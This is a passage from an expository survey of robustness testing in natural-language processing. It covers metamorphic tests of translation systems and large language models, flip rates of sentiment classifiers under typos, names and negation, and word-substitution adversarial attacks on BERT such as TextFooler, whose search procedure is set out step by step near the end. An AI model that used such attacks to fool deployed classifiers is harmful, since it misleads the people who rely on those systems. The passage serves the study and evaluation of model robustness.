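where a common subsequence is a series of words that occur in both texts in the same order. Suppose "doctor" becomes "teacher", and the two translations are "Der Arzt hat letzte Woche angerufen" and "Der Lehrer hat letzte Woche angerufen". Deleting "Arzt" and "Lehrer" makes them identical, so the similarity is 1. If the second translation is "Der Lehrer rief letzte Woche an", the best deletion leaves "Der letzte Woche angerufen" and "Der letzte Woche an". These share three words out of four, a similarity of 0.75. The threshold that the team chose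 for this measure was 0.963, so the program would report an error although both translations are correct.

The experiments used English news commentary, translated into Chinese by Google and by a Transformer that the team had trained. Two of the researchers read 298 pairs of translations and found an inconsistency in 36% of Google's and 47% of the Transformer's. The automatic reports had a precision of 77% to 81% for Google and 88% to 91% for the Transformer, depending on the similarity measure. (The 99% precision in the paper's abstract is the share of valid test sentences, not of correct error reports.)

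These figures count inconsistencies, which are not always mistranslations. TransRepair also tries to repair the inconsistencies it finds. In one version, it picks the variant of the sentence whose translation is most similar to the others and puts the original word back into that translation. On Google Translate, this made 33 of 39 changed pairs more consistent, but quality improved less often. Of the 78 translations in these pairs, 22 became better, 48 stayed about as good as before and 8 became worse.

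### Does a phrase keep its translation in a new context?

All three methods edit the sentence, and a bad edit can cause a false alarm. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) avoids edits by taking a noun phrase out of a real sentence and translating it both alone and in context. The method's name comes from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value doesn't change the program's result.

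The program Purity compares the translation of a phrase on its own with the translation of a longer text containing it. It counts the words (or characters, for Chinese) in the phrase's translation that are missing from the longer text's translation, and reports the pair if the count exceeds a threshold d. For example, Bing correctly translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" on its own, but its Chinese translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie".

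With d = 0, 154 of 194 reports on Google and 177 of 226 on Bing contained real errors. These included 123 and 142 different wrong translations, fewer than the number of reports because the same mistake can appear in several pairs. With d = 2, precision for the two systems combined rose to 94% (115 of 122 reports). Most false alarms came from words with two correct translations.

Purity would probably raise more false alarms for German than for Chinese, whose words don't change form with their role in the sentence. "The old doctor" on its own is "der alte Arzt", but in "I saw the old doctor" it becomes "den alten Arzt". Two words differ, so the distance is 2 even though both translations are correct.

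### Comparing the four methods

Gupta and colleagues and the Purity team used the same CNN sentences, so their English–Chinese results can be compared. The TransRepair row comes from a version that the Purity team rebuilt from the description, because the original code was not public.

| Method | Real errors among reports, Google | Real errors among reports, Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant testing | 67 of 103 (65%) | 68 of 102 (67%) |
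| Pathological invariance, replaced words | 182 of 303 (60%) | 183 of 338 (54%) |
| TransRepair, rebuilt | 67 of 106 (63%) | 46 of 74 (62%) |
| Referential transparency, d = 0 | 154 of 194 (79%) | 177 of 226 (78%) |

Referential transparency had the highest precision, but the percentages are less informative than they look. In the Purity experiments, a report counted as correct if either translation contained any error, even if that error did not cause the violation. The sentences averaged 19 words, and the systems of the time made many mistakes in them. If half of all pairs contained an error, a program that reported pairs at random would have 50% precision, and 65% would be only a modest improvement. Judging a method also requires knowing the error rate among the pairs it did not report.

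The methods found mostly different errors. Structure-invariant testing and TransRepair together found only 18 of the 213 wrong Chinese translations by Google that pathological invariance testing found. Much of this difference is unsurprising, because each method generates its own test sentences and can only find errors in those.

All these results describe systems from around 2020, and the companies have changed them since. Ji, Feng and Liu, in *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance*, lengthened sentences instead of replacing words. According to *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023), their rule is that the parse tree of the shorter translation should reappear within that of the longer one. They reported thousands of errors, with a precision of about 77%. When they submitted their paper, Google had fixed 15% of the errors in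 its system, Bing 32% and the Chinese service Youdao 14%.

### Half a million tests on language models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations. The 24 relations for translation come from 14 papers. The 32 for sentiment analysis come from only four papers, with 20 from a single paper. Most of the 191 relations require the output to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to change.

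The team implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, an open model. The tests covered sentiment analysis, question answering, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and naming the relation between two things in a text. They did not cover translation, so the results don't directly measure how well language models translate.

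On average, 18% of the tests failed. The failure rate was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes. Across the tasks, keyboard typos caused failures in 21% of tests, synonyms in 19% and changes in capitalization in 10%. After the program added a negation, the output failed to change as expected in 27% of tests.

For sentiment, *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) used sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews. The program prompts the model for a numerical sentiment score and counts a difference of more than 0.1 between two scores as a failure. Of 75,424 tests, 25% failed. This is not a flip rate, because a test can fail even if the review stays clearly positive.

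Three of the relations applied only to sentiment, and all of them required a stronger score:

| Change | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclamation marks for full stops | The food was great, and we will be back! | 13% |
| Emphasising adverbs | The food was really great, and we will be back. | 14% |
| Nouns and adjectives in capitals | The FOOD was GREAT, and we will be back. | 21% |

Cho and colleagues recommend the rule about capitals as one of the most useful because it found many failures with few false alarms. The rule is open to question, though, because most readers would probably agree that "GREAT" is stronger than "great", but it is less clear what capitals add to a word like "food".

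Because SST-2 has labels, the team could also check how many wrong answers the tests missed. The model's answer to the original review was wrong in about 18% of the sentiment tests. The metamorphic test caught fewer than a third of these cases (5% of all sentiment tests) and missed the rest because the answers to the original and changed reviews satisfied the rule. Another 22% of all sentiment tests failed although the original answer was right. These failures include false alarms as well as real errors on the changed review that the labels alone would not have revealed.

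### How many of the failures are real?

The researchers inspected a sample of failures by hand and judged about 60% of them (more exactly, 62%) to be real faults. The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967. Most false alarms came from faulty edits. Some edits that should have preserved the meaning destroyed it, as when a misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Others changed too little to justify the different answer that the rule expected.

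Comparing the outputs caused further false alarms. For free text, the program measures the similarity of two answers with a neural network and counts them as the same above 0.8 and as different below 0.4. It sometimes failed to count two ways of saying "unknown" as the same. Sentiment scores, which are numbers, caused fewer such problems.

Repeating the tests did not separate real faults from false alarms. When the team ran the failed tests until each had ten results, 62% failed at least six times and 28% failed every time. Real faults and false alarms were about equally likely to fail all ten times (21% and 23%). Tests with bad edits did so more often (46%), because the model received the same flawed input each time.

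If the inspected failures were representative, the two headline figures would give

0.18 × 0.60 = 0.108

so about 11% of all tests would expose a real fault and 7% would be false alarms. With 560,000 tests, that would be roughly 60,000 real faults.

But the team picked three failures at random from each combination of model, task and relation, so that relations with many failures would not dominate. This sample was not designed to be representative, so its share of real failures may differ from the share among all failures. Suppose one relation produces 400 failures, of which 30% are real, and another produces 20, of which 90% are real. Sampling the same number from each would suggest that 60% of failures are real, but the correct figure is (120 + 18) / 420 = 33%. The sample would instead give too low a figure if the relations with the most failures had the smallest share of false alarms.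 According to the *LLMORPH* paper, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task, so giving each relation equal weight could change the result considerably.

Multiplying the 25% failure rate for sentiment by 60% is even less reliable, because the 60% comes from all four tasks. The 11% also wouldn't be the error rate that users experience, because it depends on which rules the team chose, and some of those rules alter a text far more than an ordinary user would.

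Cho and colleagues conclude that testing language models causes no more false alarms than testing older language software. They compared their results with earlier studies, in which 0% to 57% of reports were false alarms. The comparison is rough because over half of those studies tested translation, which Cho and colleagues did not test.

False alarms matter less when a company wants to know whether an update has made its system worse. Terragni recommends running the same tests after every change to the model or the prompt and watching the failure rate. A bad edit will often cause a false alarm both before and after the update, so it has little effect on the change in the failure rate. The approach is less reliable if the new model phrases its answers differently, because the program may then score their similarity differently too.

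## When does a sentiment classifier change its answer, and when should it?

The review "The food was great, and we will be back" stays positive if "great" is misspelled as "graet". It becomes negative if someone rewrites it as "The food was awful, and we won't be back". A classifier can fail on either edit, by changing its label after the typo or by keeping it after the rewrite. The flip rate can measure both failures, but it should be close to 0% for edits that leave the sentiment alone and close to 100% for edits that reverse it.

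### A single wrong letter

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, searched for typos that make a classifier mislabel a film review. Their program could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. It did not change the first or last letter of a word, very common words, or words with fewer than four letters. To find a single typo, it tried each permitted edit until one made the label wrong. To find two, it kept the most damaging first typo and searched the other words for a second.

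Misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" in the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" changed the predicted label from positive to negative. The table shows accuracy under attack for four classifiers. The first three are small networks that read the sentence in both directions (BiLSTMs), and the fourth is BERT further trained on film reviews.

| Input to the classifier | No typo | One typo | Two typos |
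|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Whole words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

With one typo, the attack succeeded on 49% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, but on only 26% of those that the whole-word model had labelled correctly. This is surprising because BERT, as a subword model, can still use the intact parts of a misspelled word. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to how many different inputs the search can produce for each model. The whole-word model gives every unknown word the same vector, so nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" produce the same input, while almost every misspelling gives BERT different pieces. The rules allow 6 swaps, 7 deletions and about 200 insertions in "beautiful", and BERT's accuracy was indeed much lower under insertions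 (46.2%) than under swaps (64.1%).

Michel and colleagues found the opposite for translation, where a whole-word vocabulary made a system easier to attack with letter swaps. The results probably differ because translation depends on every word, while a review often contains several clues to its sentiment, so a classifier can miss one and still be right.

The typos barely affected how human readers judged sentiment. In a check of 50 reviews that the attack caused the classifier to misclassify, 48 had kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 reviews without typos.

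A typo that wasn't chosen to fool the classifier changes its answer much less often. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) swapped one pair of neighbouring letters in tweets to airlines. A BERT model trained on film reviews changed its prediction for 5.2% of the tweets, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained variant of BERT, for 3.8%. The rates for the commercial sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon were 5.6%, 10.2% and 10.4%. In the search by Pruthi and colleagues, one swap per review was enough to make BERT mislabel 29% of the reviews it had labelled correctly. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a change only if the probability also moved by more than 0.1.

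### Star ratings from recent language models

The October 2026 benchmark by Yu and colleagues gives comparable results for language models released in 2025. At its higher noise level, a French text had either typos or missing accents in about 10% of its words, or missing apostrophes in about 5%. Each of the six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost 0.6 to 1.8 points of accuracy, averaged over all seven tasks. Their Brier scores all rose, so their probabilities became less accurate too. However, none of the changes in the Gemma models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

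The models changed more answers than these small losses suggest, between 4.5% and 11.5% depending on the model. Qwen3-8B changed 5.9% of its answers. It went from right to wrong in 3.4% of all cases and from wrong to right in 1.6%, and the other changes were from one wrong answer to another.

One of the tasks was to predict the star rating, from one to five, of an Amazon review. Keyboard typos had the clearest effect:

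| Model | Accuracy, clean | 5% of words misspelled | 10% of words misspelled | Loss at 10%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% | 56.3% | 50.6% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 53.8% | 52.5% | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.1% | 36.9% | 35.0% | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.4% | 55.0% | 54.4% | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.4% | 51.3% | 51.9% | 2.5 |

Each figure comes from 160 reviews, so the largest loss is a net change of ten reviews and the smallest is four. All six models lost accuracy, but they rated the same reviews, so the six results aren't independent. Missing accents and apostrophes had no consistent effect on the ratings. Accuracy changed by −2.5 to +1.9 points, depending on the model.

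Keyboard typos reduced every model's accuracy more on star ratings than on the average task, probably because neighbouring ratings are hard to tell apart. If a model gives four stars a probability of 0.41 and five stars 0.39, a slight shift in these probabilities can change its answer, and predicting four stars instead of five counts as a complete error. With only two labels, the same shift would usually leave the answer unchanged.

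Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models still used the altered words. They deleted those words and measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrank. For Qwen3-8B at the higher noise level, altering the words reduced the lead by 0.11 and deleting them by 0.51. The other models showed the same pattern, so keeping an altered word was usually much better than deleting it. These averages cover all seven tasks and include missing accents, which rarely make a word hard to recognise.

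The benchmark probably underestimates the harm of real typos in one respect, because its program rejected keyboard errors that produced another common French word. Such errors can mislead a model without looking like errors.

### Names and family members

A typo doesn't change a sentence's sentiment because readers can tell which word was meant. Changing "My daughter feels devastated" to "My son feels devastated" changes the meaning, but the sentence remains just as negative. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) used 11 templates to make 8,640 sentences for such comparisons. One template is "The conversation with \<person\> was \<emotion word\>", where \<person\> could be a term for a relative, a pronoun, or one of 40 first names associated with African Americans or European Americans, such as Latisha, Jamel, Katie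 and Adam.

They gave the sentences to the teams in a 2018 contest on emotions in tweets and revealed their purpose only afterwards. Of the 219 systems, 36 predicted how positive a text was on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest predicted the strength of anger, fear, joy or sadness. For the 36 sentiment systems, the results were:

| Comparison | Systems that favoured the first group | Systems that favoured the second group | No significant difference |
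|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22 | 9 | 5 |
| African American and European American names | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems tended to score one group higher than the other, but the differences were small. In the 29 systems that favoured European American names, the average gap was 0.011 among pairs where the sentences with African American names scored lower. For gender, the average differences were at most 0.03 in systems that consistently favoured one gender, though the largest gap for a single pair across all 219 systems was 0.34. The race and gender figures aren't directly comparable because each race comparison averaged scores over 20 names per group, which cancels out much of the effect of individual names, while most gender comparisons used one pair of sentences.

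A system with no significant gender difference can still be very sensitive to a change of gender in the sentence. The significance test detects differences that consistently favor one gender, and large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Among the systems that predicted anger, 12 had no significant gender difference, but their scores for paired sentences differed by about 0.04 on average. The 21 systems that consistently gave women higher scores had average differences of less than 0.02.

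Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave the cause of the bias open. In their tests, a simple system trained only on the words of the contest's tweets gave slightly higher sentiment scores to sentences with African American names, the opposite of what most systems did. The bias in the other systems therefore probably came at least partly from additional resources such as word vectors and sentiment dictionaries.

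### When a name carries sentiment

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used real comments rather than template sentences, which are short and artificial. They took 1,000 comments that contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she" from each of four online sources, and replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures. The sentiment model returned a score from −1 to +1.

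They report two measures of how much the name matters. For each comment, the score range is the highest score minus the lowest over all names, and the score deviation is the standard deviation over all names. They then average each measure over the comments. For example, the model gave these scores to "I hate" followed by a singer's name:

| Name | Score |
|---|---|
| Katy Perry | −0.10 |
| Justin Timberlake | −0.30 |
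| Taylor Swift | −0.40 |
| Rihanna | −0.60 |

The range is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.18. On the real comments, the range averaged 0.36 to 0.42, depending on the source, and the standard deviation averaged 0.07 to 0.08. The range grows with the number of names, so the standard deviation is a better guide to how much a typical name changes the score.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested a toxic comment detector. They estimate that a name could flip the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments the detector labels toxic, but this figure doesn't apply to sentiment classifiers.

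Some of the variation may be justified. As they point out, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores. The names they use belong to controversial people, so changing the name may really change the sentiment of a few comments. An average over 1,000 comments can still show a model's general association with a name, but a single large difference may be correct. Ordinary first names, like those in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates, largely avoid this problem.

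Ribeiro and colleagues also swapped names in their airline tweets. Changing a person's name altered between 2.4% and 15.1% of predictions in the five systems they tested, and changing a place name altered between 6.4% and 20.8%. For Google's service, both rates were higher than the rate for typos.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested sentences such as "I am a black woman", which state an identity and express no opinion. The three commercial services always labelled them neutral. BERT always labelled them negative if the identity was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, but positive for others, such as Asian or straight. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that the commercial services' success on these simple sentences doesn't show that the services are fair.

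### Does the classifier understand "not"?

These tests of typos and names belong to CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed in the same paper. A tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** use simple sentences whose correct label is known.
- **Invariance tests** apply a harmless edit, after which the prediction should stay the same.
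- **Directional tests** apply an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The last two kinds are forms of metamorphic testing and need no labels. A tester can produce many sentences at once by writing a template with gaps and filling the gaps from word lists. A language model can suggest words for the lists.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. The table gives failure rates for some of the minimum functionality tests. In the tests where someone denies a negative opinion, either "positive" or "neutral" counted as correct.

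| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor. | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't. | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great. | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| I used to hate this airline, although now I like it. | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
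| Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional. | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No. | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| This aircraft is not private. | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The distance between the negation and the word that carries the sentiment seems to matter. The services did much better on "not poor" than on sentences where the two are far apart.

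The last row is misleading for BERT and RoBERTa. Their training data had only positive and negative labels, so they rarely predict "neutral". BERT failed 94.6% of the tests with plain neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", and RoBERTa failed 81.8%. Their failures on "This aircraft is not private" therefore don't show that they mishandle "not".

Google's service also failed a simple directional test. When Ribeiro and colleagues added a clearly negative sentence such as "You are lame" to tweets, the sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

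BERT was right on 91.5% of real film reviews that contain a negation, and RoBERTa on 93.9%, despite BERT's failures in the table. Real reviews usually contain other clues. A sentence that calls a film "not funny" may also call it "dull", so a classifier can label it correctly without connecting "not" to "funny". The template sentences lack these other clues, so they test whether the classifier makes that connection.

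A 100% failure rate on a template identifies a construction that the classifier can't handle. It doesn't measure how often the classifier mislabels real reviews, because hundreds of sentences from the same template are close to a single test case repeated, and customers may seldom write that way. The result is still useful to developers. The team behind Microsoft's service spent about five hours with CheckList and found many bugs they hadn't known about, although they already tested the service extensively and had their own tests for negation.

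### Reviews rewritten to reverse the sentiment

Another way to test whether a classifier keeps its label when it should change it is to have people rewrite real reviews. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to revise IMDb film reviews. Each revision had to reverse the sentiment, remain coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers call the results counterfactually revised reviews because each one shows what the writer might have written with the opposite opinion.

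Some workers replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others made subtler changes, such as putting "realistic" in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. Kaushik and colleagues inspected every revision and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam.

They then trained a BiLSTM on different sets of reviews:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
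|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The classifier trained on originals did little better than chance on the revisions. Kaushik and colleagues attribute this to clues that accompany the sentiment without expressing it, such as the film's genre. If most horror films in the training data got bad reviews, for example, the classifier could learn to treat the word "horror" as negative. A worker who revises a negative horror review to make it positive leaves that word in place. BERT's accuracy fell less than the BiLSTM's.

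However, the revisions may differ from the originals in style. A classifier trained on revisions reached 89.1% on other revisions, while one trained on originals reached 79.3% on originals. The workers may have expressed sentiment more uniformly or more obviously than the original reviewers did. Part of the drop to 55.7% could therefore come from the difference in style rather than from missed changes in sentiment.

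In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) gave the same kind of work to researchers who knew the task well. A contrast set consists of small variations on one test example, usually with a different correct label. The researchers made the edits without looking at a model's predictions, so that they wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. In one IMDb review, a film that "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" became one that "creates a deep connection with the audience".

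BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the 488 edited ones. To check whether the edited reviews were also harder for people, researchers who hadn't written them labelled at least 100 pairs. Their accuracy was 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so the difficulty was specific to the model.

### How often did BERT keep its label?

Gardner and colleagues also report contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model labels every version correctly. Unlike CONSIS, it requires the model's label to change whenever the correct label does. BERT's contrast consistency on IMDb was 77.8%.

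This number makes it possible to calculate how often BERT failed to change its answer. The two reviews in a pair have opposite correct labels, so a classifier that gives both the same label gets exactly one right. Therefore

share of pairs with an unchanged label = accuracy on originals + accuracy on edits − 2 × contrast consistency

which gives 93.8 + 84.2 − 2 × 77.8 = 22.4%. BERT kept its label in about 22% of the pairs, and almost never got both reviews wrong.

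The two accuracies alone don't determine this share. For the BiLSTM of Kaushik and colleagues, which classified 79.3% of originals and 55.7% of revisions correctly, it could be anywhere from 24% to 65%. It is 24% if the classifier gets the revision wrong whenever it gets the original wrong, and 65% if it never gets both versions of a review wrong.

Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a classifier fails near a particular review, but a good score can't prove that it handles all similar reviews, because nobody can write every variation. Writing each edit by hand usually takes one to three minutes, but language models can now write them automatically. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) used such edits to test a film-review classifier, and suggests using them to find broad weaknesses, which people can then examine with their own edits.

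### Does adding "not" always reverse the sentiment?

Inserting a negation with a program takes less work than either method. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, applied this edit and three supposedly harmless ones to about 200 short reviews in November 2026. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, further trained on film reviews.

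| Edit | Desired result | Share with that result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Same label | 100.0% |
| Typo | Same label | 98.5% |
| Changed word order | Same label | 96.5% |
| Inserted negation | Different label | 28.5% |

Karanam and Bhargav conclude that DistilBERT is sensitive to typos and struggles with negation. The first conclusion is weak, since typos changed the model's answer for only three of 200 reviews (1.5%), and changes in word order caused more than twice as many flips. Some of the word-order changes produced errors few people would make, such as "seems it like i have been waiting".

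The low figure for negation depends on the assumption that every inserted "not" reverses the sentiment. This is true when "The movie was good" becomes "The movie was not good", but less clear for longer sentences. "The food was not great, and we will be back" combines a complaint with a promise to return, so reasonable readers could disagree about the label. Karanam and Bhargav's own example, "The movie was not good and entertaining", is odd and might mean the film was entertaining but not good.

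Their program also produced ungrammatical sentences. It changed a review that calls a heavy-handed film "almost laughable" into "not the heavy-handed film is almost laughable as a consequence". Most readers would probably still take this as criticism, since it keeps the words "heavy-handed" and "laughable", but DistilBERT changed its label to positive. Under the rule, this is the desired result, although keeping the negative label would have been more sensible.

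If inserting "not" reversed the sentiment of 60% of the sentences, a perfect classifier would change 60% of its labels, but the test would count the other 40% as failures. The 28.5% figure should therefore be compared with the share of altered sentences that people judge to have the opposite sentiment, not with 100%.

The program may also have counted failures incorrectly. Karanam and Bhargav list two examples of failures under negation, the sentence about the heavy-handed film and one in which "bad thing" became "not bad thing". In both, the label changed from negative to positive, which is what their rule requires. If they only chose the wrong examples, the 28.5% figure stands. If the program counted every changed label as a failure, DistilBERT actually changed its label in 71.5% of cases. Until someone repeats the count, the experiment is poor evidence of how DistilBERT handles negation.

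CheckList and the contrast sets provide the stronger evidence that classifiers miss changes in sentiment, because people wrote the sentences or checked the edits. But those experiments tested commercial services and research models from 2019 and 2020, so they don't show how often a 2026 language model makes the same mistake. Yu and colleagues tested newer models, but only with edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. Cho and colleagues come closer to measuring this with their negation tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, but the failure rate they report covers several tasks and includes false alarms.

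### Why one robustness score is not enough

It is tempting to combine such results into a single number. For DistilBERT, the average over the four edits is

(100 + 98.5 + 96.5 + 28.5) / 4 = 80.9%

A program that labels every review positive passes all three tests that require the label to stay the same and fails every negation test. It averages 75%, within six points of a real classifier, although it is useless. If the test had nine harmless edits for every negation, the program would score 90%.

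A low flip rate after typos also doesn't predict how well a classifier handles negation. In the CheckList results, Microsoft's service changed its prediction after 5.6% of the typos and RoBERTa after 3.8%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's service failed every time and RoBERTa failed 7.2% of the time. RoBERTa's results show that a classifier can ignore most typos and still react to negation.

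Reporting two separate flip rates avoids the problem, one for edits that people judge harmless and one for edits that people judge to reverse the sentiment. How much each rate matters depends on how the classifier is used. A restaurant chain, for example, might use one to forward negative reviews to its staff. If a misspelling flips a positive review to negative, someone spends a minute reading praise from a satisfied customer. If the classifier overlooks the "not" in "The food was not safe to eat", the staff may never see the complaint.

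## Do word-substitution attacks prove that sentiment classifiers are fragile?

A classifier may change its label when "wonderful" replaces "great" in a review, and a spell checker can't prevent this mistake because "wonderful" is spelled correctly. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published several programs that search for such replacements. They reported that changing a small share of the words made BERT mislabel most of the reviews it had labelled correctly. Critics replied that most of the replacements were not synonyms.

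### How TextFooler finds its replacements

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack for later work to build on. It needs the classifier's probabilities but not its weights. For each review that the classifier labels correctly, the program works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this influence, and leave out very common ones such as "the".
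2. For the most influential word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from a table of word vectors. The makers of this table adjusted it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining neighbour in the review, and discard it if the similarity score for the altered text is too low. The score is the cosine between two vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a vector.
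5. If any remaining candidate flips the label, keep the one that changes the text least according to the similarity score, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

The influence in step 1 is

influence = P(correct label for the full review) − P(correct label without the word)

If deleting the word flips the label, the program also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's influence. With only two labels, this doubles the influence.

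Suppose a classifier gives "The food was great, and we will be back" a 0.88 probability of being positive, and 0.60 when "great" is removed. The influence of "great" is the difference, 0.28. If "tremendous" lowers the probability to 0.55 and no other candidate lowers it further, the program keeps "tremendous" and tries to replace "food" as well. It therefore chooses the replacement that passes the filters and lowers the probability the most at each step until the last, when it looks for the mildest one.

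For BERT models trained on three collections of reviews, the results were:

| Reviews | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |

The percentages of changed words amount to roughly 3, 13 and 21 words per review. Ranking the words was essential to the attack. When the program changed the same share of words in MR but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

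Jin and colleagues also had two people check 100 altered MR sentences. Human labels for the original and altered versions agreed in 92% of cases, and similarity averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 (dissimilar) to 1 (similar). However, these sentences came from an attack on an LSTM, a smaller network, and the team did not have people check the reviews that fooled BERT.

### Other ways to choose candidates

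Three other attacks also replace influential words until the label flips, but they get their candidates elsewhere.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a large dictionary database. It can also replace a name with another of the same type that is common in texts with a different label. To decide which word to replace first, PWWS multiplies how far the best replacement lowers the probability of the correct label by a weight that grows with how far that probability falls when the word is treated as unknown. On IMDB, changing only 3.4% of the words reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 84.9% to 2.0%.

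*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to generate replacement words. The attack gives BERT the complete review and takes the words with the highest predicted probability at each position. Because the input includes the original word, the replacements should stay close to it in meaning. The attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words.

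BAE hides the word first, so BERT has to fill the gap from the context alone. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) warn in *BAE* that if "good" is hidden in "the food was good", BERT may suggest "bad". Both BERT-based attacks therefore remove known antonyms when the task is sentiment analysis. BAE can also insert new words next to the existing ones.

### The case that most of these attacks are invalid

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran all four attacks against BERT models trained on news articles and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. They paid online workers to judge 100 substitutions from each attack. Five workers rated each substitution after seeing two versions of an eleven-word excerpt with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement that "the change preserves the meaning of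 the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table counts a substitution as valid if its average rating was above 5 (somewhat agree).

| Attack | Success rate on Yelp | Valid substitutions | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90.5% | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 92.2% | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 93.5% | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 31.5% | 3% | about 1% |

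The last column is a calculation, because the workers judged single substitutions and most attacks make several. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If q is the share of valid substitutions and pᵢ the share of successful attacks that changed i words, their estimate is

share of valid attacks = p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

With q = 0.24, a one-word attack has a 24% chance of being valid, a two-word attack 5.8% and a three-word attack 1.4%. TextFooler replaced 16% of the words on average when attacking the Yelp training data, which is eight words in a 50-word review. By the formula, an eight-word attack has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being valid. Almost all of the 4% therefore comes from attacks that changed only one or two words.

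Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning, and that the attacks succeed mainly by "feeding poor data to the model".

### Are the substitutions independent?

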